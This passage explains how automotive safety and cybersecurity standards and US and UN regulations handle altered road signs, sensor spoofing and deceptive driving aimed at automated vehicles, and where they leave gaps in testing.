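ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how engineers can do this kind of risk assessment. They identify what needs protection, how somebody could compromise it, how bad the result would be and how feasible the attack is. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker needs. An engineer could treat an altered stop sign as a threat to the integrity of the camera's output. The standard doesn't require a particular defence or a minimum detection rate, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about the same sign.

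ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a person in an unusual costume. It excludes cybersecurity threats. The standard therefore covers a stop sign that is too faded for a detector to recognise, but may not cover one that somebody has altered to hide it from detectors. The hazard is the same in both cases, and the vehicle can't detect intent. If a company's safety team leaves altered signs to the security team, and the security team considers only electronic intrusion, nobody will test the vehicle against them.

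Deceptive movement fits ISO 21448 better because ordinary drivers also drift, hesitate and change their minds. Engineers therefore have to consider these movements whatever the motive. But tests based on normal traffic may miss a rare path that an attacker has searched for.

UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways, comes closest to a measurable requirement on how a vehicle must respond to another road user's movement. As originally adopted, it requires the vehicle to avoid a slower car that cuts in if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and

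time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The rule makes no exception for a driver who disguised the lane change, so it covers one form of deceptive movement. It doesn't set a comparable limit on braking for a cut-in that never happens.

The UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a safety management system, monitoring in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. If the vote went ahead as planned, the regulation would take effect in early 2027 at the soonest. A safety case could cover altered objects and deceptive driving, but requiring a safety case is not the same as testing a system against either.

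### Rules in the United States

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and as of early 2026 none of those standards covers the cybersecurity of automated vehicles or how their software predicts what other road users will do.

The clearest official mention of these attacks is in NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, jammed or spoofed LiDAR and radar, blinded cameras, and false detections provoked in machine-learning software. The guidance therefore covers altering an object without breaking into the vehicle's systems, but it isn't binding and doesn't list deceptive movement.

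A 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Neither test involves deliberate deception, so a car could pass both and still brake for a projected image of a pedestrian. As issued, the rule applies from September 2029.

NHTSA can also demand a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no specific standard covers it. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix a security weakness after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. But no US recall appears to have been based on an altered object or another driver's deceptive movement, so it is unclear how well NHTSA would expect vehicles to resist either.
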